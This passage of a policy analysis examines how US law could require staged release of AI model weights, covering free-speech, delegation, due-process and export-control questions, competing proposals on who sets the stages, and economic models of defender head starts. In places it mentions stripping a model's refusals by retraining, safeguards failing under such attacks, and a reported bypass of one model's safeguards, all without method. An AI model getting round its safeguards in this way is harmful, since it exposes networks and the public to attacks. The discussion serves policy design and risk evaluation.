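A dispute over the California AI Transparency Act is more relevant to model weights. The Act requires large providers to put hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a provider must revoke a licence if it knows that the licensee has removed the system's ability to add labels. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are meant to be permanent. They proposed requiring developers only to tell users about good practice.

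They won part of what they wanted in drafts of SB 1000, a 2026 bill to amend the Act. *sb 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* explains that amendments in June limited the duty to licensees the provider can identify, and made clear that the provider need not monitor how people use its system. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download would rarely have to do anything under that duty. But the August draft would have removed the Act's threshold of one million monthly users, so individual hobbyists who published an image model would have had to comply with the labelling rules.

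From 1 January 2027, whatever happened to SB 1000, the Act also forbids websites that offer model weights for download to knowingly provide a system that fails to add the required labels. The penalty can be $5,000 a day for each violation. Of the state rules discussed here, this one acts most directly on the distribution of weights, although it concerns labelling, not dangerous abilities. A staging law could similarly forbid websites to knowingly host weights that are still in a restricted stage. It would need a public list of those models, since sites would otherwise have no way of knowing which ones are restricted.

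Slater argues that a developer's duties should depend on what it actually knows and controls. That principle makes a staging duty easier to defend than a duty to revoke licences, because a developer fully controls the weights until it releases them. The objection about permanent licences still applies to gated download. If vetted researchers received the weights under an ordinary open-source licence, they could legally pass them to anyone. The developer would have to use a temporary licence that forbids sharing, as Stability AI did for researchers in 2022, and switch to an open one on publication.

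## Whether US law permits compulsory staging

Congress could probably require developers to release dangerous models in stages, but no US court has ruled on a law of this kind. A developer could argue that the law violates freedom of speech, that the agency enforcing it lacked authority from Congress, or that the agency acted without a fair procedure. Courts have settled parts of each question in cases about other subjects, and legal scholars disagree about much of the rest.

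| Question | What courts have decided | What rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| Is software speech? | Some appeals courts protect source code that conveys ideas, but allow limits on what code does | Whether model weights count as speech |
| Can the government require approval before publication? | Sometimes, if the scheme has strict safeguards | Whether a staging law would need them |
| Can a federal agency rely on a vague statute? | Not for decisions of major economic or political importance | Whether compulsory staging is one |
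| Must the government hear a company before acting against it? | Usually, unless the matter is urgent | When a developer gains a right to publish |
| Does export law cover the use of a hosted model? | No ruling | Whether reading a model's answers amounts to receiving its technology |

### Whether weights are speech

People who argue that weights are speech often start with the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it. The department refused permission for both the program and the paper describing it, and Bernstein sued. A federal district court ruled that both were speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed about the source code, the version programmers write and read. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source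 code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

The panel's opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, and the State Department then settled (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Other appeals courts have used similar reasoning. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In 2001 the Second Circuit applied the amendment to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing the program because the order targeted what the program did. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

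Rozenshtein argues that weights resemble object code. Nobody writes them by hand, even an expert cannot read ideas in a list of billions of numbers, and people share them mainly so that computers can run the model. Studying weights can teach someone about the model, but he uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to argue that this does not make them speech. People can also learn about padlocks by taking one apart, and nobody thinks a padlock is speech.

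He accepts that the First Amendment may protect people's use of a model, but replies that most users rely on hosted models and do not need the weights. Hosted access is little help to a hospital that needs a model on its own premises. Still, his argument makes a staging law easier to defend than a ban, at least while the public can use the hosted version. A stage open only to vetted users would be harder to justify this way.

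Paradis (2024) argues the opposite in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He sees a language model's weights as data that represent a body of human writing. The developer chose that writing and decided how much each part should count, as an editor would. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that compiling other people's speech is expressive even when a social media company does it with algorithms. Paradis does not think it matters that people cannot read weights, because nobody can read the raw data of a digital photograph either, and the First Amendment protects music that states no idea.

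Others focus on what models write. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026) argues from the public's right to receive information, whatever its source. The legal scholar Peter Salib replies that an AI system's answer is neither the user's speech nor the developer's, so it deserves only the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speech, such as loudspeakers.

Paradis's argument would be strong against a law that delayed models trained on left-wing newspapers, because that law would punish an editorial choice. It is much weaker against a law that covers any model that can break into computer networks, regardless of its training data. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that the second kind of law restricts model weights because of what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits, even on source code.

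The classification determines how much the government has to prove. If weights are not speech, the government needs only a plausible reason for the law. If they are partly expressive and the law limits their function, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must have an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than that aim requires. Paradis wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. It requires the government to have a compelling aim and to tailor the law narrowly to it.

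Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to deny First Amendment protection to model weights but advise lawmakers to plan for courts granting it. They especially worry that, because most safety tests examine the text a model writes, a court might decide that the law restricts certain content, such as instructions for making weapons, and apply strict scrutiny. A staging law could reduce that risk by requiring tests of whether a model can break into a practice network, which is closer to conduct than to speech.

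A staging law might survive even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organisations, without proof that either was about to attack. Mark and Scher conclude that a court could accept a risk of future harm as a reason to hold back a model. The comparison is imperfect, because that ban covered help to named organisations, whereas a staging law would keep weights from everyone.

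### Whether a duty to wait is a prior restraint

A prior restraint stops someone from publishing before any court has found the publication unlawful. American courts are more hostile to it than to punishment after publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study by the Defense Department. Mark and Scher take from that case the rule that a court may block publication only if it is certain to cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a district judge found that a magazine article on how to build a hydrogen bomb met this standard, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

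Courts are more tolerant of licensing schemes. If weights are speech, Mark and Scher expect a court to treat compulsory approval as an "administrative" prior restraint. Such a restraint is lawful if the scheme has clear standards, requires prompt decisions, lets applicants go to court, and puts the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. The Supreme Court developed these requirements in cases about other kinds of licence, including a 1965 ruling on film censorship in Maryland. It does not require all of them for a neutral rule about the time, place or manner of speech, such as a permit system for events in a park.

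Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. A case decided two months earlier supports this recommendation. In February and March 2026, the government barred federal agencies and defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. An official who could delay a model's release at will could punish a critic in the same way, whether or not the model's weights are speech.

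### How a fixed delay and an evidence gate would fare

If a statute required developers to wait 90 days between opening a hosted service and publishing the model's weights, officials would have no discretion over the length of the wait and so could not use it to favor allies or punish critics. The delay would also end automatically. A court would probably see the requirement as closer to a neutral timing rule than to censorship, though no court has considered such a rule for weights.

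A fixed delay holds back safe models for as long as dangerous ones. Under intermediate scrutiny, that would probably be acceptable if the law covered only models with specified dangerous abilities. Under strict scrutiny, a judge would ask why the delay was 90 days and not 30, and why it should continue after defenders had finished their repairs. Congress would need evidence of how long those repairs take. It would also have to decide who determines whether a model is covered. A threshold based on computing power leaves little room for dispute but is a crude measure of danger. A threshold based on ability requires an official to use judgment, so the law would again need safeguards.

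An evidence gate is better tailored, because a model that passes can be released immediately. But an agency has to decide whether the model has passed, so a prudent drafter would include all four safeguards.

To make its criteria clear, the agency would publish which abilities it tests, under what conditions, and what result counts as a failure. The federal framework of August 2026 could not meet this requirement while it remains unpublished. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists the framework's coverage among the open questions.

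A short deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the agency misses it. Automatic approval would protect developers from a slow agency, but it could allow the release of a dangerous model, which can't be undone, just because the agency was short of staff. A safer rule would let the agency ask a judge for one brief extension, with reasons, and allow publication if the judge refuses.

The burden of proof is harder to fit into an evidence gate. Many supporters of staged release want developers to demonstrate safety. Mark and Scher describe approval schemes that require this, yet they also put the burden of justifying a refusal on the government, without explaining how to reconcile the two. One solution would be to require the developer to run specified tests and hand over the results, and require the agency to prove that those results show a failure. If the evidence were evenly balanced,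 the developer could publish.

That arrangement would work for hacking, where a model either gets into the practice network or does not, but it would work badly for dangers that nobody can yet measure well, because the agency would often lose. A fixed delay may be easier to defend for those dangers.

Both designs also need court review within days, and the statute could let the judge examine sensitive test results in private.

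Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein write that a gate could fail even intermediate scrutiny if officials rejected every application without reading it, or deliberately set a standard that no developer could meet. But they think a standard is lawful if officials set it for genuine safety reasons, even when no current model can pass. They compare it to a ban on open fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. This distinction could decide a case about open-weight models, because a highly capable one may be unable to pass a test with its safeguards removed. The agency should therefore record its reasons for each threshold when it sets it.

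### What Congress would have to delegate

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and the Supreme Court has recently become stricter in enforcing that limit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authorisation from Congress before it could push power companies from coal to other sources of energy, because the decision was so important to the economy. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

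Mark and Scher are certain that approval of AI models would also count as a major question. No court has said so, but private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone, so a judge would struggle to call the subject unimportant. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can broadly restrict the release of weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology sets voluntary standards and cannot enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to support his executive order on AI, is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market.

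Congress would have to state plainly that an agency may delay the publication of weights. The statute would have to include a principle to guide the agency's choices, but it would not need to list every test. A president could not grant the agency this authority by executive order.

Ordinary procedure is also slow. Before a significant rule takes effect, the White House budget office can review the draft for up to 90 days, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can then take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer comments. Asking ten or more developers the same questions requires separate clearance. Mark and Scher say getting it can take 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268.

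They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from most of these procedures. A complete exemption would be risky, because public comment helps an agency find mistakes, and courts strike down rules that ignore important evidence. Congress could instead put the stages, the maximum delay and the right of appeal in the statute, and let the agency quickly update only its tests and thresholds and take public comment soon afterwards.

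Officials cannot avoid these limits by acting informally. In the Anthropic case, the Defense Secretary announced in an online post that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the post as a final decision that Anthropic could challenge, because contractors had to obey it immediately. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

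### What due process requires

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process. To decide how much procedure is required, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the government's reasons for not providing more.

The August ruling applied this test to the government's blacklisting of Anthropic. The court held that the government should first have told the company what it planned, disclosed its unclassified evidence and allowed a written reply. The government could not skip these steps by citing national security in general terms. The federal appeals court in Washington had recently required similar steps before the government labels a firm a "Chinese military company".

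A reply from Anthropic would probably have shown that officials were wrong to fear that the company could disable or alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not dispute this in court.

The ruling offers only limited guidance on a staging law, because it comes from a single district court and concerned Anthropic's reputation and its right to compete for government work, not a right to publish a model. To claim a property right, a developer would need "a legitimate claim of entitlement". The Supreme Court set out that standard in 1972, when it found that a university lecturer on a one-year contract had no such claim to a second year.

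Congress could decide when the entitlement begins. If a statute lets a developer publish after 90 days, the developer has a weak claim on day 30 and a strong one on day 91. An agency should then give notice and a hearing before extending the wait. Mark and Scher point to a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court required Georgia to hold a hearing before suspending a driver's licence.

The Supreme Court has made an exception for emergencies, letting officials seize diseased food before hearing the owner. A developer about to publish dangerous weights presents a similar problem, because nobody can undo the release. A staging law could let the agency immediately impose a hold of a few days, as long as it gives its reasons and hears the developer before the hold expires.

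The June directive against Anthropic lacked most of these protections. The government might have cited the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards to defend its haste, but no court tested that defence.

### Whether export law could do the job instead

Even as written, export law was a poor fit for the June directive. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department's letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to nearly all foreigners and did not identify any such use.

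Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. It is disputed whether someone who prompts a hosted model and reads the answer has received the technology. According to the Harvard article, they probably have not, because they never see the weights or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to technology does not count as receiving it, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

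The government's best reply is that foreign companies can use distillation to imitate a hosted model. But a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote use, which suggests its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

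Legion LegalTech's lawsuit might have settled the question, but it ended without a ruling. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports the company's claim that the directive exceeded the government's authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers law behind many sanctions.

Export law fits unpublished weights much better, since a foreign employee who handles them does receive the technology. A Biden administration rule put some weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Commerce could still try to control a particular company's weights by sending that company a letter. A gated download to foreign researchers would be easier to control under export law than a hosted service.

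Export law largely stops applying once a developer has published a model's weights for everyone. The regulations exempt published software, and *The Open Weight Paradox* describes the exemption for weights as a known gap with no workable solution. A developer could therefore escape export control by choosing the most open form of release, which a staging law would put last.

Commerce might try to close the gap by requiring a licence before anyone posts weights online, on the ground that foreigners could download them. No court has ruled on such a requirement for weights. It would closely resemble the rule that Bernstein challenged, and would be harder to defend because the export statute does not mention AI models. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, uses the June directive to argue for clearer legislation, and Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set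 the standards and procedure. A statute written for the purpose could cover the first publication of weights regardless of who might download them, so courts would not have to decide what counts as an export.

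## Who should set the stages: the main proposals

A staging law has to name someone to choose the stages and decide when a model moves between them. Researchers, companies and people who answered a government consultation have suggested several candidates. Nobody has tried any of these proposals as law, so they show only what informed people expect to work.

### NTIA's option and its recommendation

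In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, studied whether the government should restrict open-weight models. The agency received more than 300 public comments (NTIA, 2024).

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* includes compulsory staged release among its options. Developers would have to widen access gradually while they evaluated the model's risks and effects in use. An agency could also review a model's licence before the developer released the weights.

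NTIA cited a comment by the risk analyst Anthony Barrett, who wanted developers to begin with secured or structured access. They would keep the weights private until "no substantial risks or harms have emerged over a sufficient time period" and they had enough confidence in how they managed the risks. The passage NTIA quoted gives no figure for the length of the delay or the amount of evidence required, and Barrett addressed his proposal to developers, not Congress. A period of hosted access without apparent harm is also weak evidence that releasing the weights would be safe, because the provider's filters may have prevented the harm.

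NTIA did not recommend the option. Its *Recommendations* advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. Each risk would have its own warning signs, threshold and possible responses, such as limiting the public to hosted access. NTIA found the evidence on marginal risk insufficient either to justify restricting weights at the time or to rule out restricting them later.

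It also argued that a ban would cut off the evidence the government needed. That is a good argument against a ban but a weaker one against staging, since people can study a model at every stage. Staging would still delay evidence about how people use unmonitored copies.

NTIA's finding about risk is out of date because models have become much stronger since 2024, but its advice to track the capability lag is still useful. This lag, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. A restriction works best during that time, before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Hugging Face said in its *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. If that pattern continues, a slow decision-maker will often decide too late.

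Another comment, *Recommendations to NTIA on Open Models* (2024) by the AI policy working group AIPGWG, recommended that the government assess marginal risk at every level of access between fully closed and fully open. For a staging law, this would mean estimating how much danger publishing a model adds when people can already use it through an API.

### Four later proposals

| Proposal | Levels of access | Who decides | Status |
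|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Early API access for defenders; fine-tuning and internal access for vetted users; monitored public access; open weights | The developer | Advice |
| Tse and colleagues | Full release, restricted or staged release, or suspension, depending on risk | The developer | Advice |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Use without the weights; download for verified researchers; open weights | Developers, using thresholds from government institutes | Advice to developers and governments |
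| *MAIAM* | Open learning models; controlled research models; frontier models for vetted organisations | An independent body, such as a national safety institute | Proposal for regulation |

Thinking Machines wants the developer to choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports. In its proposed stages, defenders with early API access look for weaknesses and repair them, and some can then fine-tune the model to build better defences. Vetted researchers examine the model's internals, and monitored public use reveals patterns of misuse before the developer removes the controls. The company also wants the stages to move quickly, so that defenders' lessons are still relevant when the next model arrives.

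Thinking Machines' decision to publish Inkling shows how a developer might apply part of this proposal. Staff tested the model, and four outside organisations tested it independently. The company also trained a version to comply with harmful requests. That version did about as well as existing open-weight models at dangerous tasks, so the company published Inkling's weights. The tests were sensible, but Thinking Machines chose the comparison and decided how much extra risk would be "material". It also sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial reason to recommend that as a stage.

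Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model, because even a maliciously altered copy would pose an acceptable risk. The developer must suspend the release of a red model. For a yellow model, it may use staged release or one of the other restricted forms of access described earlier.

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled team could make it do and how well society could withstand the harm. A model can therefore move from yellow to green without changing, once defenders have repaired enough software. This gives a waiting period a clear purpose. But Tse and colleagues ask for one overall judgement and set no separate test for each factor, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a court would struggle to enforce such a judgement.

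They want developers to retest the affected parts of a model whenever the form of release changes. This rule would be easy to put into law, and it would remove the doubt in the EU's Code of Practice about the move from an API to open weights.

*Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes leaving most models open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, researchers could apply for approval to download it, much as they apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment that keeps the weights out of reach. The developer would never publish a model that it could not release safely.

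Under this plan, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Developers would write their own staged-release plans. The download stage would carry the same risk of leaks as LLaMA's release, so the sandbox is a better default for a dangerous model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel expect the rules to develop through measures ranging from voluntary efforts to binding laws, but they have not drafted a statute.

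*MAIAM* would go furthest in taking the decision away from developers. The first of its three tiers is for deliberately limited educational models with open weights. The second is for research and development models, with controls that tighten as the models become more capable. The third is for frontier models, which only vetted organisations may use and whose weights stay private.

An official body would rate each model from 1 to 3 for its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating determines the tier:

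T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

A model with modest capabilities that ran part of a power grid could therefore end up in the third tier because of the stakes alone. This rule is cautious, but it lets a single crude rating override three careful ones. The autonomy rating is particularly worrying because it pushes a model towards the third tier if the model can work for long periods with authority to act outside the chat window, as many ordinary coding assistants now can.

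A model also moves to a tier with wider access only when new evidence changes its rating, not after a set time. None of the four ratings depends on whether people can already download an equally capable model, so a regulator could keep restricting a model for years after the restriction had stopped protecting anyone.

### Bills in Congress

None of the 2026 federal bills described here would require staged release. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats. It went to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

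The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new report that includes the assessment. This would close the gap in California's law for models that are already available through an API. But no official would have to approve the release, and the developer could publish the report and the weights at the same time.

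The bill's emergency powers come closer to staged release. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and could limit the order to particular users or access channels. An order could therefore forbid a company to publish a model's weights while leaving its API open. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

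The Secretary would have to state what would end the restriction and, if the developer asked, justify the restriction at an expedited hearing. The June directive against Anthropic included neither protection. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out another export-control letter on that ground.

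These powers are useful against open weights only if the Secretary learns of the danger before publication. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier, which would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. That duty covers only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller company could publish a dangerous model that no verifier had seen.

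Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous models. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). No developer can do that to downloaded copies, so if the duty covered open-weight models, it would amount to a ban on publishing them.

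Senate negotiators have discussed a broader power. The government could block the release of certain advanced models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Blocking a release is different from staging it, though an agency could use the threat of a block to negotiate stages.

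Other plans concern different duties. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has presented her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an office to oversee frontier models, but it lapsed.

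### Five possible decision-makers

The ratings below are judgements based on these proposals and on how governments and companies have behaved so far.

| Decision-maker | Expertise | Access to information | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on its own model | Complete | Days | Poor | Mostly to its owners |
| Regulator | Strong on law, often weak on models | Whatever the law lets it demand | Months to write rules | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Courts and legislature |
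| Government testing institute | Strong, with access to secret intelligence | Good if developers must cooperate | Weeks, if it has enough staff | Similar to a regulator's | Through its department |
| Independent evaluators | Strong in their specialities | Whatever the developer or the law allows | Weeks | Depends on who selects and pays them | Contract or licence |
| Standards body | Broad | Little about unreleased models | Often years | Mixed, since companies supply many experts | Weak |

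A developer knows most about its model and can act fastest, but its competitors do not have to be as cautious. In 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests and deliberately trained a version to carry out malicious tasks. It published gpt-oss after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those models may have been just as safe, but outsiders had no common standard for checking.

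A regulator can impose one standard on everyone, and developers can appeal its decisions. Its main weakness is that it writes rules slowly. *MAIAM* describes statutory thresholds as authoritative but slow and coarse, and recommends an independent evaluation body instead. But such a body would still need legal powers to stop a release, and developers would need someone to appeal to.

A government testing institute could combine technical skill with access to classified information, if it had enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a plan that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. CAISI's capacity would therefore limit how much the requirement could achieve. If developers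 submitted 15 models in a year and CAISI could finish only ten evaluations on time, a third of the models could be released before testing was finished.

The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry, because there are only about five leading AI companies. This is a good argument for starting with the government. But a law on open weights would also have to cover companies just behind the leaders, so the workload would be larger than for those five alone.

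Institutes also have different priorities. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts the UK's focus on frontier safety with Singapore's greater interest in how people apply AI, and notes that the future of the American institute was uncertain in 2025. A law that relies on an institute should specify the institute's duties and funding so that a new government cannot quietly drop the work.

Independent evaluators could add capacity, but a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would address this by licensing evaluators and setting rules on conflicts of interest. It would also protect them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms might take the work without that protection, but it would leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

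Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, suggests in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government provide independent checks at first and gradually hand them over to approved private firms, while keeping the authority to act. Developers could choose accredited verifiers but would also face audits assigned by the government. Assigned audits are a better basis for release decisions, because the auditor does not depend on the developer for its next job.

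A standards body is the least suitable of the five to decide on individual releases. *Beyond the Binary* argues that formal international standards are too slow for AI and that safety institutes should act in the meantime. Standards could still help countries use the same test methods, so that developers would not have to repeat similar tests for each government.

### Dividing the task

Each candidate has some weakness, so the best arrangement probably divides the work. Congress would name the harms that justify a delay, an agency would set the thresholds, and evaluators would test the models.

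Congress is well placed to decide which harms matter, such as attacks that shut down hospitals, but numbers in a statute become outdated quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order used "tens of billions of parameters" in its definition of powerful models. NTIA pointed out that Meta's later Llama 3 8B, which had too few parameters to meet that definition, did better on several tests than Llama 2 70B, which had enough. An agency can correct such a threshold much faster than Congress can.

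The FRONTIER Act already divides the work similarly. It defines catastrophic risk, gives a new Commerce official the power to set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, and has private verifiers assess the largest developers. But developers would still set their own risk thresholds and decide whether to publish, as they do under the EU's Code. A staging law would have to give the agency at least the power to set the risk thresholds.

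Dividing the task can make it hard to know who is responsible for a mistake. If a dangerous model were approved, the agency could blame the evaluators, who could reply that they had run only the tests the agency required. The law should therefore require one named official to sign each decision and give reasons, so that a developer or a court knows whose judgement to question. The agency could also charge developers a fee and use it to pay evaluators it selects. That would make evaluators less dependent on developers, although developers might still gain influence over the agency.

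### One borderline model, two decisions

Suppose a company wants to publish Rowan, an imaginary model for writing and testing software. With its refusals removed, Rowan breaks into 46 of 100 practice networks, compared with 42 for the best model that people can already download.

Under Thinking Machines' approach, the company decides by asking whether Rowan would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Rowan's four extra successes could be luck, because if the two scores come from independent samples, the 95% range for the true difference runs from about 10 points in the other model's favour to 18 points in Rowan's. The company finds no material increase in risk and publishes the weights after a short preview.

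Under *MAIAM*, an independent body decides. It first puts Rowan near the top of the second tier, where approved users might be able to download it. But retraining removes Rowan's refusals, so the body can provisionally move it to the third tier and keep the weights private. The company could reverse this by proving that the safeguards hold. Tse and colleagues report that current safeguards typically fail under such attacks, so the provisional decision could last indefinitely.

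Both decision-makers had the same test results, but they disagreed, partly because the company looked for proof of added danger while the official body wanted proof of safety. Only the company compared Rowan with what people could already download. A regulator that made the same comparison might also have allowed publication, so a law should specify what a model is compared with and who bears the burden of proof, as well as who decides.

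If the task were divided, the agency would set the largest acceptable difference before anyone tested Rowan and tell evaluators how precisely to measure the actual difference. If the limit were 10 points, a test on 100 networks could not show whether Rowan met it. With 1,000 networks and the same success rates, the range would narrow to roughly zero to 8 points, and Rowan would pass. Building that many realistic networks would be expensive, but the agency could reuse them for later models.

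## Fixed delays and evidence gates compared in economic models

Whoever sets the stages has to decide what ends each one. A fixed delay ends on a known date, whereas an evidence gate opens only when an AI model passes a test. Researchers have compared these rules in mathematical models, which simplify real releases too much for a legislature to use them to set the length of a delay. The mathematical models are more useful for identifying the facts that the choice of rule and delay depends on, such as how quickly defenders repair software and how many AI models are dangerous.

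### A bank, an attacker and a head start

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. Policymakers can give the bank a period of exclusive access to a new AI model, and can make the bank pay for some or all of the harm from a breach.

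The head start gives the bank time, and liability determines how hard it works during that time. Making the bank pay for everything would speed up its repairs, but an attacker who expects quick repairs will hurry to find a flaw before it is fixed, which undoes part of the benefit.

In an invented example, raising the bank's liability from half the harm to all of it makes the bank spend 10 more on security. Expected harm would fall by 15 if the attacker did not react, but the attacker hurries, so it falls by only 7 and society ends up 3 worse off. Partial liability can therefore be better than full liability, even when the bank has a head start.

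An attacker who does not yet have access to the model cannot respond this way. The best level of liability therefore stays the same or rises as the head start gets longer, and Gans finds that full liability is best in his main case if the head start is long enough. But a longer head start also delays everyone else's access to the model. If the loss from that delay is large, a shorter head start with partial liability can be better.

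These costs determine whether it is best to withhold the model, stage its release or release it immediately. Withholding makes sense if the public would gain little from the model and repairs cannot remove much of the danger. Immediate release makes sense if the public would gain a lot or the bank has little to repair. Staging makes sense in between, where a limited wait removes much of the danger. If AI becomes better at finding flaws for both sides, staging is best in more cases, but the head start need not be longer. A legislature should therefore not assume that each stronger model needs a longer delay.

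Gans draws these policy conclusions for a bank whose initial exposure is small, so they may not hold for a hospital with old, badly maintained software. Gans also assumes that the bank repairs the flaws it finds, which is optimistic. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that the main constraint is now fixing known flaws, and that companies do not measure what share they fix before shipping a product. The slow repairs in open-source software during Glasswing fit this argument. Making volunteer maintainers liable might lead them to quit rather than fix flaws faster.

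Many banks would not get the head start either. In May, WAMC's *Are bank accounts still safe in this era of rapidly advanced AI* (2026) named only JPMorgan and Bank of America, out of about 4,000 US banks, as having early access to Mythos. Glasswing's unnamed members may have included other banks.

### How long defenders need

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how long a head start defenders should get. In their game, an AI developer gives defenders a new model some weeks before attackers get it. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a repair, which takes users about nine weeks to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an attack, or work backwards from a published repair.

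Each step has some chance of success per week, and the average time it takes is one divided by that chance. For a defender with Mythos Preview, the estimates are 31% for finding a flaw, 31% for writing a repair and 37% for testing it. With one week for shipping, the average total is

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks.

An attacker with Mythos needs about 7 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26), while one who still has the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks. If both sides get Mythos at once, the attacker is usually ready first, but a head start for the defender reverses the order.

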